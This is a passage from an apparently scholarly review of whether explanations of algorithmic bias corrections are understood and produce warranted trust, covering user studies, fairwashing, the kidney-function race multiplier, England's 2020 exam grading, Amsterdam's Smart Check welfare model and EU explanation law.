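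None of the invented decisions involved a correction. The demographic style comes closest to explaining one, because it reports outcomes by group. It drew some of the sharpest comments in the 19 interviews that preceded the experiments. One participant said that such percentages gave the person affected nothing to act on, and another objected to the idea that "your gender determines how you act". A bank that tells a woman its approval rates for women risks the same reactions, even if it is describing a correction that helped her.

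### Professionals

Professionals might understand fairness reports better than the public does, since such reports are part of their work or close to it. Verheyden and colleagues are among the few who have tested this. They worked with HR specialists to design a dashboard that showed how fairly a system suggested vacancies to job seekers. It displayed four measures: demographic parity, the adverse impact ratio, whether similar candidates got the same result, and a measure based on counterfactual fairness. It also combined them into an overall score whose weights users could change.

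The HR employees and job seekers took the same nine-question test before and after using the dashboard for about 17 minutes. Six of the questions required written answers, so guessing would not have helped much. The HR employees did not score significantly higher than the job seekers. The median for everyone was already 40% on the first test, so the gain was small. Some of it could be practice, because no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard. The HR employees alone showed no significant improvement.

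Self-reported understanding was again a weak guide to knowledge. It correlated at only 0.26 with people's test scores, but at 0.51 with how familiar they said they already were with fairness measures. Familiarity had little relation to the scores. The people most likely to volunteer as experts on a fairness report may therefore be confident without being better informed.

Participants did better at finding the problem than at explaining it. When asked to name the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice, 42 of the 70 answered correctly, and many of the others named the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("women"). Test scores did not predict who succeeded, but time spent on the tasks did. Verheyden and colleagues note that the dashboard displayed the worst scores prominently, so people could find them without knowing what they measured. Finding the worst scores might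 be enough to notice that a correction has failed, but choosing between cut-offs of 55 and 52 requires knowing what each of them equalises.

The dashboard also had a causal graph for investigating why a group fared badly. Only ten people used it when the researchers gave them that task. Seven named it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but two of these seven could not interpret it correctly on the test.

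Specialists confuse these measures too. Verheyden and colleagues warn that people may wrongly take a high impact ratio as a sign of fairness, but those people would be right under the paper's own definition, in which low values indicate discrimination. Kandul and colleagues report equal-opportunity figures of 78% and 69%, but the other figures in their paper imply about 95% and 87%. The reported figures match a different measure, the share of people sent to coaching who then found work. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) summarises Saha and colleagues as showing that equalised odds is hard to understand, although equal false negative rates had the lowest scores in that study. These are small slips in careful work, but they suggest that an operator should have someone check the wording and arithmetic of a correction explanation before customers see it.

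The remaining evidence on professionals comes from observation, interviews and surveys, not scored tests. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), people in industry thought aloud as they used software for measuring and reducing unfairness. The participants needed more help putting fairness problems in context and discussing them with colleagues who had no technical training. Kandul and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which practitioners felt overwhelmed by the number of fairness measures and had little guidance on choosing among them. Someone who picked a measure because the software listed it first would struggle to justify that choice, as a full explanation of a correction requires.

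*Towards Responsible AI* (2022) found that data scientists preferred to assess fairness with measures that compare groups. Loan officers agreed that groups mattered, but they concentrated on individual applicants, and above all on whether each could afford the loan given their income and outgoings. Few tools support that kind of assessment. If a data scientist at the invented bank explains its correction, they will probably say that the bank now approves 80% of both the women and the men who would repay. A loan officer assessing a woman who scored 56 will want to know whether she can afford the repayments, which those approval rates don't show.

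None of these studies gave professionals a correction, such as a pair of cut-offs, and asked them to predict whose decisions it would change. None of them tested clinicians or auditors.

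## Whether explanations produce warranted trust

People who misread an explanation of a bias correction may still trust the bank more for having sent it. That trust is warranted only if they would have trusted a worse or less fair system less. Suppose researchers test two explanation letters by asking people to rate their trust, from 1 to 7, in a fair lending model and a discriminatory one.

| | Trust in the fair model | Trust in the unfair model | Average | Difference |
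|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reassuring letter | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Informative letter | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A bank that judged the letters by average trust would choose the reassuring one. The informative letter leaves the average at 4, but only it steers people away from the unfair model. Raising average trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to succeed.

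Corrections make it harder to judge whether trust is warranted, because they can improve a system in one respect and harm it in another. One correction to the replica of the Ontario college's system narrowed the gaps in error rates between women and men, but it also missed many more struggling students of both sexes. An adviser who learned this should have more confidence that the system treats the sexes alike and less confidence in its predictions. A single question about trust would not separate these two judgments.

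### Noticing that a model is fairer

*Explaining Models* (2019) reports an early experiment on whether people can tell a biased model from a debiased one by reading explanations of their decisions. Dodge, Liao and colleagues trained one model on raw COMPAS records and another on records processed to reduce racial bias. The processing reduced the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no effect, and accuracy stayed at about 67%. This was not a post-hoc correction, because it changed the training data.

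The researchers recruited 160 American crowd workers. Each saw six defendants, one model's predictions about them, and one of the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues used. For each defendant, participants rated how fairly the software had made the prediction, from 1 to 7. They rated the debiased model significantly higher (p = 0.03), although the researchers do not report telling them about the debiasing. Participants rated fairness rather than trust, but warranted trust should also be higher for the debiased model.

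About a third of the participants thought it was fair to use race in such predictions, or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the debiased model as any fairer. Explanations of how the model worked in general, such as the weight of each input, also raised the fairness ratings of people who already trusted machine learning. This is a warning sign, because a person's general attitude to software is not evidence of whether a particular model is fair.

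Explanations of individual decisions were better at exposing unfair treatment. The most explicit was the sensitivity style, which told participants when a defendant of another race would have received the opposite prediction. Changing the defendant's race flipped the raw model's prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, but Dodge and colleagues chose two of the six cases that each participant saw from those 23. If the six had been picked at random, a participant would have had an almost 90% chance of seeing no such case. A refused applicant reads only one explanation, so she could easily receive an accurate one from a biased model and find nothing wrong with it.

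The same style of explanation could lead people to object to a group cut-off. If the invented bank explained its decisions this way, the woman who scored 57 would read that the bank would have refused her had she been a man. Many of the participants who objected to the use of race would probably object to this too, even though the cut-off is meant to make the bank's treatment of women and men more equal.

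### Understanding an unfair model and trusting it less

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, measured both comprehension and trust in a much larger study. Their 818 participants, mostly not experts in machine learning, saw a model's recommendations on loan applications with a chart explaining each one. The model was trained on census records and strongly favoured men. One of the seven examples showed a man and a woman identical except for their sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

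The researchers first compared six existing charts, including three based on Shapley values or similar contributions. They asked participants what the model would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision each way. People who answered more of these questions correctly tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28), so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust.

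Perceived bias seems to explain the link between comprehension and lower trust. In the study's statistical model, each extra point of comprehension came with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias came with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. After accounting for perceived bias, comprehension had almost no remaining relation to trust. This result supports the use of explanations, because people who understood an unfair model had a reason to distrust it. It also counts against promises that better explanations will make customers more trusting.

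People's own sense of understanding was again a poor guide, correlating at only 0.33 with their test scores.

Three further experiments changed one thing at a time. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the size and direction of each input's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
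| Making the unfair model's bias harder to notice | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second row is the best evidence in the study that explanations can support warranted trust. The unfair model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Trust rose when the researchers replaced it with a model that met demographic parity for sex and age. The third row shows that trust also rose, by almost half as much, when the model stayed the same and only the chart changed. The chart that concealed more added graphs that appeared when the user pointed at an input. The one that concealed less dropped the axes and other clutter. A bank could not tell from improved trust ratings alone whether it had changed the model or only the chart.

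The figure of 0.44 probably does not apply to post-hoc corrections. Kaufman and colleagues built fairness into the second model during training, and participants could see the result in its charts, where sex no longer had a significant effect. A group cut-off does not change the score's attributions, so the invented bank's charts would look the same before and after its correction and give people no reason to trust the corrected model more. The correction that Begley and colleagues added to their census model closed the gap by giving sex a large offsetting effect, so a chart of the corrected model might even make it look worse. The participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study also saw only output explanations and read no account of what had made the second model fairer.

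Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory simply because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants called both models discriminatory, though the researchers suggest that a dataset with only two sexes may have made them feel excluded.

Trust was linked more strongly to people's prospects than to the model's fairness. People trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or expected a refusal they agreed with. The difference was 1.26 standard deviations, almost three times the effect of the fairer model. This is a correlation, so it may partly reflect trusting people expecting good treatment. Still, a lender that surveyed only successful applicants would probably get favorable results however it made its decisions.

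Bias was also unusually easy to see in this study, because sex appeared by name in the charts. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected attribute directly with models that used a proxy. People more inclined to trust AI in general rated the model as fairer only when the bias came through the proxy. They also tended to make more unfair decisions when working with a biased model. When a correction acts through a proxy, as FRAPPÉ did with marital status, a reader may need to be told that the proxy is connected to the protected attribute.

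### Accurate detail that misleads

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested how far irrelevant information could raise trust in a model that deserved none. The model, which the paper calls "a glorified if statement", predicted that Black male law graduates would fail the bar exam and that all other graduates would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most people pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so most of the Black men who were predicted to fail had in fact passed.

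The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on the model's origin that named a prestigious university. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's grades and test scores with other people's. The information was correct, but Correll and colleagues had selected it carefully. For example, the profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results. Giving the model's predictions instead would have made the pattern easier to spot.

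The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Its members had followed the model in 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% for the others. The third group's trust scores averaged 25.3, against 16.8 for the group with the least information, and its satisfaction with the explanation averaged 34.2, against 26.4 for the other two groups.

The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. Participants who saw more information rated the model as fairer on race, at about 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other two groups, and nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

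Correll and colleagues connect these results to fairwashing, in which explanations make a model look fairer than it is. The term, which they take from a 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues, suggests deceit, and fairwashing can be deliberate, as when a company builds a misleading surrogate to hide discrimination from an auditor. But explanations can also make a model look too fair when they contain no false statements and nobody means to mislead. A team that adds every chart its software offers, hoping to be open, could reassure readers just as the third group's display did.

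The study is limited because the groups were small, the model was deliberately absurd, and no group saw the relevant information, which was the model's pass rates by race and sex. Showing those rates to another group would have tested whether participants notice a relevant fact among irrelevant ones. The experiment therefore shows that a long, accurate explanation can still mislead people, but it does not show that long explanations must do so.

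Operators could fairwash a corrected model in the same way. The Ontario college could have published the size of its dataset, the name of the fairness method and the narrower gaps between women and men. This would all be true and sound conscientious, but it would leave out the extra struggling students the system now missed. Readers cannot find such an omission by checking the published facts, so the operator has to decide in advance which figures it will always report. These should include error rates for each group.

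### Warning people about bias

An explanation might improve decisions even if it does not affect trust ratings. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles with photographs. Each participant did this under three conditions, in varying orders: unaided, with advice from an AI system, and with advice plus a chart of the system's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of this bias and how much each input contributed.

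The researchers used no real AI system. They balanced the advice so that it had no systematic relation to who reoffended, and they produced the bias charts with a random number generator. This gave them tight control over what participants saw, but it also meant that participants could not do better by learning when to follow the advice. The experiment can therefore show whether a warning about bias changes behaviour, but not whether people learn to trust the right systems.

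For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about women and men, and between decisions about Black and white candidates. They ignored the direction of each gap, so one person's bias against women would not cancel out another's bias against men. The average gaps fell sharply across the three conditions. But participants also made more decisions in each successive condition, which alone would shrink the gaps.

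In the condition without AI, each participant judged four women and four men. Getting three of the women right and two of the men produces a gap of 25 percentage points, although a single decision accounts for it. With 16 women and 16 men, one decision moves the gap by only about six points. If a person is right with probability 0.6 regardless of the candidate's group and judges n people in each group, the average gap is roughly

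√(2/π) × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, so the formula gives the gap to expect from people with no bias at all.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Decisions about each group (n) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Gap expected by chance | 28 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| Reported gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
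| Reported gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

The reported gaps are all close to the chance figures but slightly below them. An exact calculation gives 27, 19 and 14 points, so the approximation doesn't explain the shortfall. The likely cause is the study design, in which each group contained equal numbers of people who reoffended and people who did not. This tends to even out a participant's accuracy across groups. For instance, someone who granted parole to everyone would be right about exactly half of each group and have no gap.

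Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran a simulation with synthetic data before the study. They found that the differing numbers of questions had no significant effect. They do not say what accuracy they assumed, how many people they simulated or which measure they compared, so it is hard to know why their result differs from the calculation above. For 48 unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, the expected fall from 8 decisions to 32 is about 13 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so a simulation of that size should usually detect it.

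The charts may still have helped, but the pattern is not evidence that they did, because chance alone explains it. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether they helped. Comparing equal-sized samples of each person's decisions in the existing data could partly answer the question.

The rise in the share of parole refusals that were correct, from 45% to 53% and then to 63%, may have a similar cause. Half of the candidates reoffended, so 60% accuracy implies that more than half of all refusals were correct, even when participants worked alone. The 45% average therefore suggests that participants who refused few people, or nobody, pulled it down, which is more likely with eight decisions than with 32.

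The other findings do not depend on the gaps. Participants agreed with the AI system 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant difference. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, but participants misread the direction 40% of the time. Participants also found the tool significantly harder to use with the chart.

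People can also act on fairness advice without trusting its source. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), an AI system coached people to make fairer decisions, and many became less unfair. Of the 49 people coached, eight wrote that they were convinced by the system's idea of fairness and had recognised a bias of their own. Others doubted that the system was impartial. A loan officer might likewise apply the invented bank's cut-offs correctly while thinking them wrong, and a measure of reliance would not reveal that disagreement.

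### Telling people about a correction

In most of these experiments, participants saw how a model behaved but were not told about any correction. Experiments that do describe a fairness measure are mostly about hiring, and they suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on what they are told.

The least informative message is an assurance that the system is unbiased. *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (University of Kansas, 2025) describes how Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy tested this kind of assurance in an experiment with nearly 250 people. Participants applied for a job online, then learned whether they had got it and whether a manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm had decided. Some also read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known not to be biased. Compared with no assurance, this raised perceived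 fairness when a manager was involved but lowered it when an algorithm had decided alone.

Piercy concludes that companies do better to say little about their use of AI, whether or not that is just. This may be sound advice on reputation. But the participants read a claim with no rule, figures or evidence, and they had good reason to doubt it. The result is little evidence about explanations of a correction that people could check. The participants responded better to a specific reason for a decision, such as a missing qualification that other applicants had.

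Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, told people which fairness rule a hiring algorithm followed. According to Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*, one group read that the algorithm ignored protected attributes, another that it kept selection rates similar across groups (demographic parity), and a third that it gave equally qualified applicants the same chance (equal opportunity). Only the first description made the algorithm seem fairer than it did to a comparison group. The improvement came mainly from women and non-binary people, and the effect on men was not significant.

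Operators that use a group cut-off cannot honestly give the description people liked best, that the system ignores sex, because the cut-off treats the same score differently depending on sex. That description is also a poor sign of fairness, because proxies can stand in for sex. FRAPPÉ and the corrections of Franks and Miroshnikov come closer to fitting it, but a lender that used them and told applicants "we ignore your sex" would omit that it had used sex to design the correction.

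Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, found that people stopped insisting on ignoring protected attributes when doing so put marginalised groups at a disadvantage. The effects were similar among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. People seem to value blindness as a way of protecting those groups. They might therefore be more willing to accept a bank's separate cut-offs if the bank first showed how many creditworthy women it had turned away under a single one.

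Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, give reason for caution here. They described an algorithm to 1,193 Americans, about half of whom read about hiring and half about bail. Some were told that the algorithm treated similar people equally whatever their group. Others were told that it favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar people, or that it favoured the historically privileged. A comparison group was told nothing about how it treated groups. The description of an algorithm that favours marginalised groups is the closest to a truthful description of a group-specific cut-off.

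Participants gave equal treatment the best ratings for fairness, trust, objectivity and support in both settings. In hiring, they rated favouring the marginalised above favouring the privileged, but less fair and less objective than an algorithm they knew nothing about. In bail decisions, they rated favouring the marginalised as badly as favouring the privileged. An operator that openly described its cut-offs as favouring the marginalised might therefore lose trust.

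Participants were divided by politics and race, which the averages do not show. In hiring, liberals viewed the version that favoured the marginalised about as positively as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, the clearest split was by race, with non-white participants more favourable than white ones. Liberals were more likely to name groups such as racial minorities when asked who had been marginalised. Lima and colleagues think beliefs about who has been marginalised explain the disagreement. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying those beliefs.

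Some participants first read two paragraphs about how employers or courts had discriminated against certain groups and continued to do so. This had no significant effect on their ratings of any version. A lender might still win people over with a justification like the one the nurse received, because the paragraphs named no groups and described no errors in the algorithm itself. People can agree that society has treated some groups unjustly without thinking that the model was wrong. Nyarko and colleagues' results suggest that an argument about the model's own errors, such as "Our model turned away many women who would have repaid", might work better, but neither study compared the two.

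These studies also measure approval, but both approval and disapproval can be unwarranted. Someone may distrust a lender for using a separate cut-off for women, even if that correction works as intended. Someone else may admire a lender for ignoring sex, even though its model penalises career breaks.

People can also dislike the results of debiasing without being told about it. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave 202 American students suggestions for what to study. Some suggestions came from a system trained only on people of the student's own gender, and others from a system that removed gender information from its representation of each user. The students accepted fewer of the debiased suggestions, with an average score of 0.279 out of 1 compared with 0.372. They were least likely to accept subjects that they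 thought the other gender dominated.

The researchers conclude that people's own biases can defeat a fair system. Those biases may partly explain the result, but the debiased system was also adjusted to suggest popular subjects less often, so students might have rejected some suggestions because they were obscure. Moreover, 82% of the students had already settled on a subject. The paper does not mention telling students about the debiasing, so it does not show whether an explanation would have changed their minds.

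Taking part in a correction may build trust more reliably than reading about one. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), domain experts helped to generate and check new training data for groups that were underrepresented in the original data, and their trust ratings rose afterwards. One expert said that validating the data showed its quality and the model's accuracy on it. These experts had better grounds for trust than someone who only reads that a system is unbiased. But the higher ratings do not show that their trust would have fallen if the correction had gone wrong, and they may have thought well of the system because they helped to improve it. Because the method changes the training data, operators that cannot retrain their models cannot use it.

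No experiment appears to have shown people both the rule of a post-hoc correction and the decisions it changed, and then measured whether their trust in the corrected model was warranted. The film study by Alves and colleagues comes closest, but its notice did not state the rule or identify the films that had moved.

The materials for such an experiment already exist. McConvey and colleagues have two versions of the reject option, one that widened the gap between domestic and international students and one that narrowed it. The sentence "we give borderline students from disadvantaged groups the benefit of the doubt" describes both. Researchers could show each adviser one version, with either that sentence alone or the sentence plus each group's figures before and after the correction. If the sentence alone raised trust in both versions equally, it would be fairwashing the version that widened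 the gap. If adding the figures raised trust in the version that narrowed the gap and lowered it in the other, the fuller explanation would have produced warranted trust.

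## Corrections explained to the public and under the law

Three cases show how people responded when public bodies explained corrections that affected them. None combines an AI model with a post-hoc correction, so each is an imperfect test.

| Case | What the correction adjusted | AI? | Post-hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-function equations in the US | An estimate based on a blood test | No, a short formula | No. Researchers fitted the race multiplier together with the rest of the formula, though anyone could remove it afterwards |
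| Exam grades in England, 2020 | Teachers' assessments of their pupils | No, a statistical procedure | In form, yes, but it corrected teachers instead of a model, and aimed at equal standards across schools |
| Amsterdam's "Smart Check" | A model that flagged welfare applications | Yes | No. The city reweighted the training data and retrained the model |

### A multiplier for race

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. An equation from 2009, which many American laboratories adopted, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies used to develop it, Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

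In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a white patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result got 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and did not yet qualify.

Few corrections are easier to explain than the race multiplier. Many laboratories printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The doctors, medical students and patients who campaigned against the multiplier understood how it worked. They asked why a social category belonged in a biological measurement, which result applied to someone with one Black parent, and whether there was good evidence for the common explanation that Black people have more muscle. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that leaves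 out race.

Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared its estimates with measured kidney function in about 4,000 people.

| Median error, in the equation's units | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

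The difference between the groups' errors was 3.2 units with the multiplier and 7.5 with the new equation, so someone who wanted more equal errors would have kept the multiplier. But the direction of the error matters too, because an estimate that is too high can delay a referral or a place on the transplant list. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, narrowed the difference between the groups without using race, and the task force recommended using cystatin C more widely.

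The simplicity of the rule also made it possible to compensate patients. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to identify Black patients whose place on the waiting list the multiplier had delayed, and to credit them with the lost time. A hospital with the old blood results only had to repeat the calculation without the multiplier. This would be much harder with a correction that used a lottery or depended on a random seed.

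### A procedure for exam grades

When the British government cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers were generous, and their grades would have raised the share of A-levels (the exams that decide university places) at A or A* from about 25% to about 38%.

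Ofqual's procedure first calculated what share P of a school's entries in a subject should get each grade:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p) = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The regulator used national data to predict this share from pupils' earlier exam results, and q is the prediction for the current pupils and p is the prediction for the previous ones. The number r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were on record. Suppose 10% of a school's previous pupils got an A, the predictions are 14% for the current pupils and 12% for the previous ones, and r is 0.8. Then P is 10 + 0.8 × (14 − 12) = 11.6%, or about three pupils in a class of 25. Those three grades would go to the pupils at the top of the teachers' ranking.

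In larger classes, the procedure did not use the grades teachers had proposed. In classes of about five or fewer, where the school's past results were too sparse to be reliable, it used the teachers' grades unchanged. For class sizes in between, it combined the teachers' grades with grades based on the school's past results. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools.

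Ofqual published a 319-page technical report on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. The procedure had lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers had proposed. Four days later, after protests, Ofqual and the government abandoned the procedure and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

A 319-page technical report is a poor explanation for an 18-year-old. A school could have given a pupil a better one: "Your teachers ranked you fourth out of 25, and our past results allowed three As." This is short and accurate, but it would probably have strengthened her objection, because she would have learned that strangers' results limited her grade and that she could have done nothing about it. The report also analysed results by sex, ethnicity and economic background and found no sign that the procedure had introduced bias, but this did not explain why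 an individual pupil had missed a university place.

Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, told a parliamentary committee that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the procedure. He was defending his organisation after a failure, so his view isn't neutral evidence. But the protesters did ask for the grades their teachers had given them, not for a clearer explanation of the formula.

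### A welfare model built to be explained

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher proportion of their applications. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that analysed the system, the city chose a type of model that is relatively easy to interpret. The model used 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or another protected attribute, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

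The city had to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice affected how biased the first version looked.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

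Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate in the third row, the difference was 70%. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants were worse off, because flags against them were more often mistaken.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of applicants in the two groups. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else.

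#### What the city explained

The city gave its fullest explanation to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. According to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the team described the model's purpose, data, inputs and bias analysis in detail and answered questions. The council used this information to object to inputs including year of birth, and the developers removed inputs that might discriminate.

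The council still wanted the project stopped. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review and its partners that the Pulitzer Center republished, quotes a March 2022 letter in which the council called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said the council had wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?", which a description of the algorithm's 15 inputs does not explain.

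The council never assessed the correction. The city found the first version's bias against migrants in May 2022, two months after the letter, and reweighted the data later. The case therefore does not show how affected people would have responded to an explanation of the reweighting, but it does show that they can understand a model well enough to improve it and still reject its purpose.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could equalise the results for migrants as a whole while the model still treated migrant women unfairly. He argued that fixing this could still leave a problem for migrant women in particular postcodes. To answer this objection, the city would have needed results for many small groups rather than more explanation, and such results become less reliable as the groups get smaller.

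The public received much less detail. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in its entry *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not mention the reweighting or the chosen measure of fairness, and it gives no figures. It still made this claim about equal treatment after an edit in September 2025, about two years after the pilot had cast doubt on it, so readers who trust the model because of the entry cannot learn from it that the claim is in doubt.

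#### What happened in the pilot

In 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The city also investigated more people, but the share of investigations that found something hardly improved.

The summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because it rests on the counts of right and wrong flags for each group. However, the city calculated those counts itself and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The model had also replaced the old process during the pilot, so the two could not be compared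 directly.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% relative difference between the sexes would be about three percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten. The pilot gave the city a reason to worry, but it may have been too small to show whether the model was biased.

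Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals, and nobody had explained or corrected those decisions in the same way.

Better procedures might not have won over many of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

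### What European law requires an operator to explain

According to its register entry, Smart Check made no automated decisions because employees reviewed its advice. This matters legally because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved" to people subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union widened this category in 2023 by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

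In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the credit agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. But the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy.

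The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

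The judgment doesn't mention bias corrections, but its wording seems to cover some of them. If the invented bank refuses a man who scored 58, the procedure it actually applied included his sex and a cut-off of 60 for men. A letter that listed only his income and debts would leave out personal data the bank used. "You scored 58, and we require 60 from men and 55 from women" would be accurate and concise.

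One passage in the ruling comes closer to requiring a before-and-after explanation. The Austrian agency had told the woman one result while another had counted against her, and the court said her right would cover an explanation of the difference. A lender that sends applicants their base score and then bases its decision on a corrected one could face the same demand. Applicants can rely less on this passage if the lender never disclosed the base score.

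The duty is weaker for a correction built into training. If Amsterdam's applicants had been able to use this right, the city could have described how the retrained model handled their data without mentioning that an earlier version had treated migrants worse. The court also did not mention any duty to publish approval rates for each group or to defend the choice of fairness target. Of the five parts of the nurse's correction explanation, the rule is the most likely to be covered, followed by the effect on her. An applicant might argue that the target is one of the "principles", but the data and the justification fit the court's wording less well.

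An operator can't avoid the duty simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, if the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

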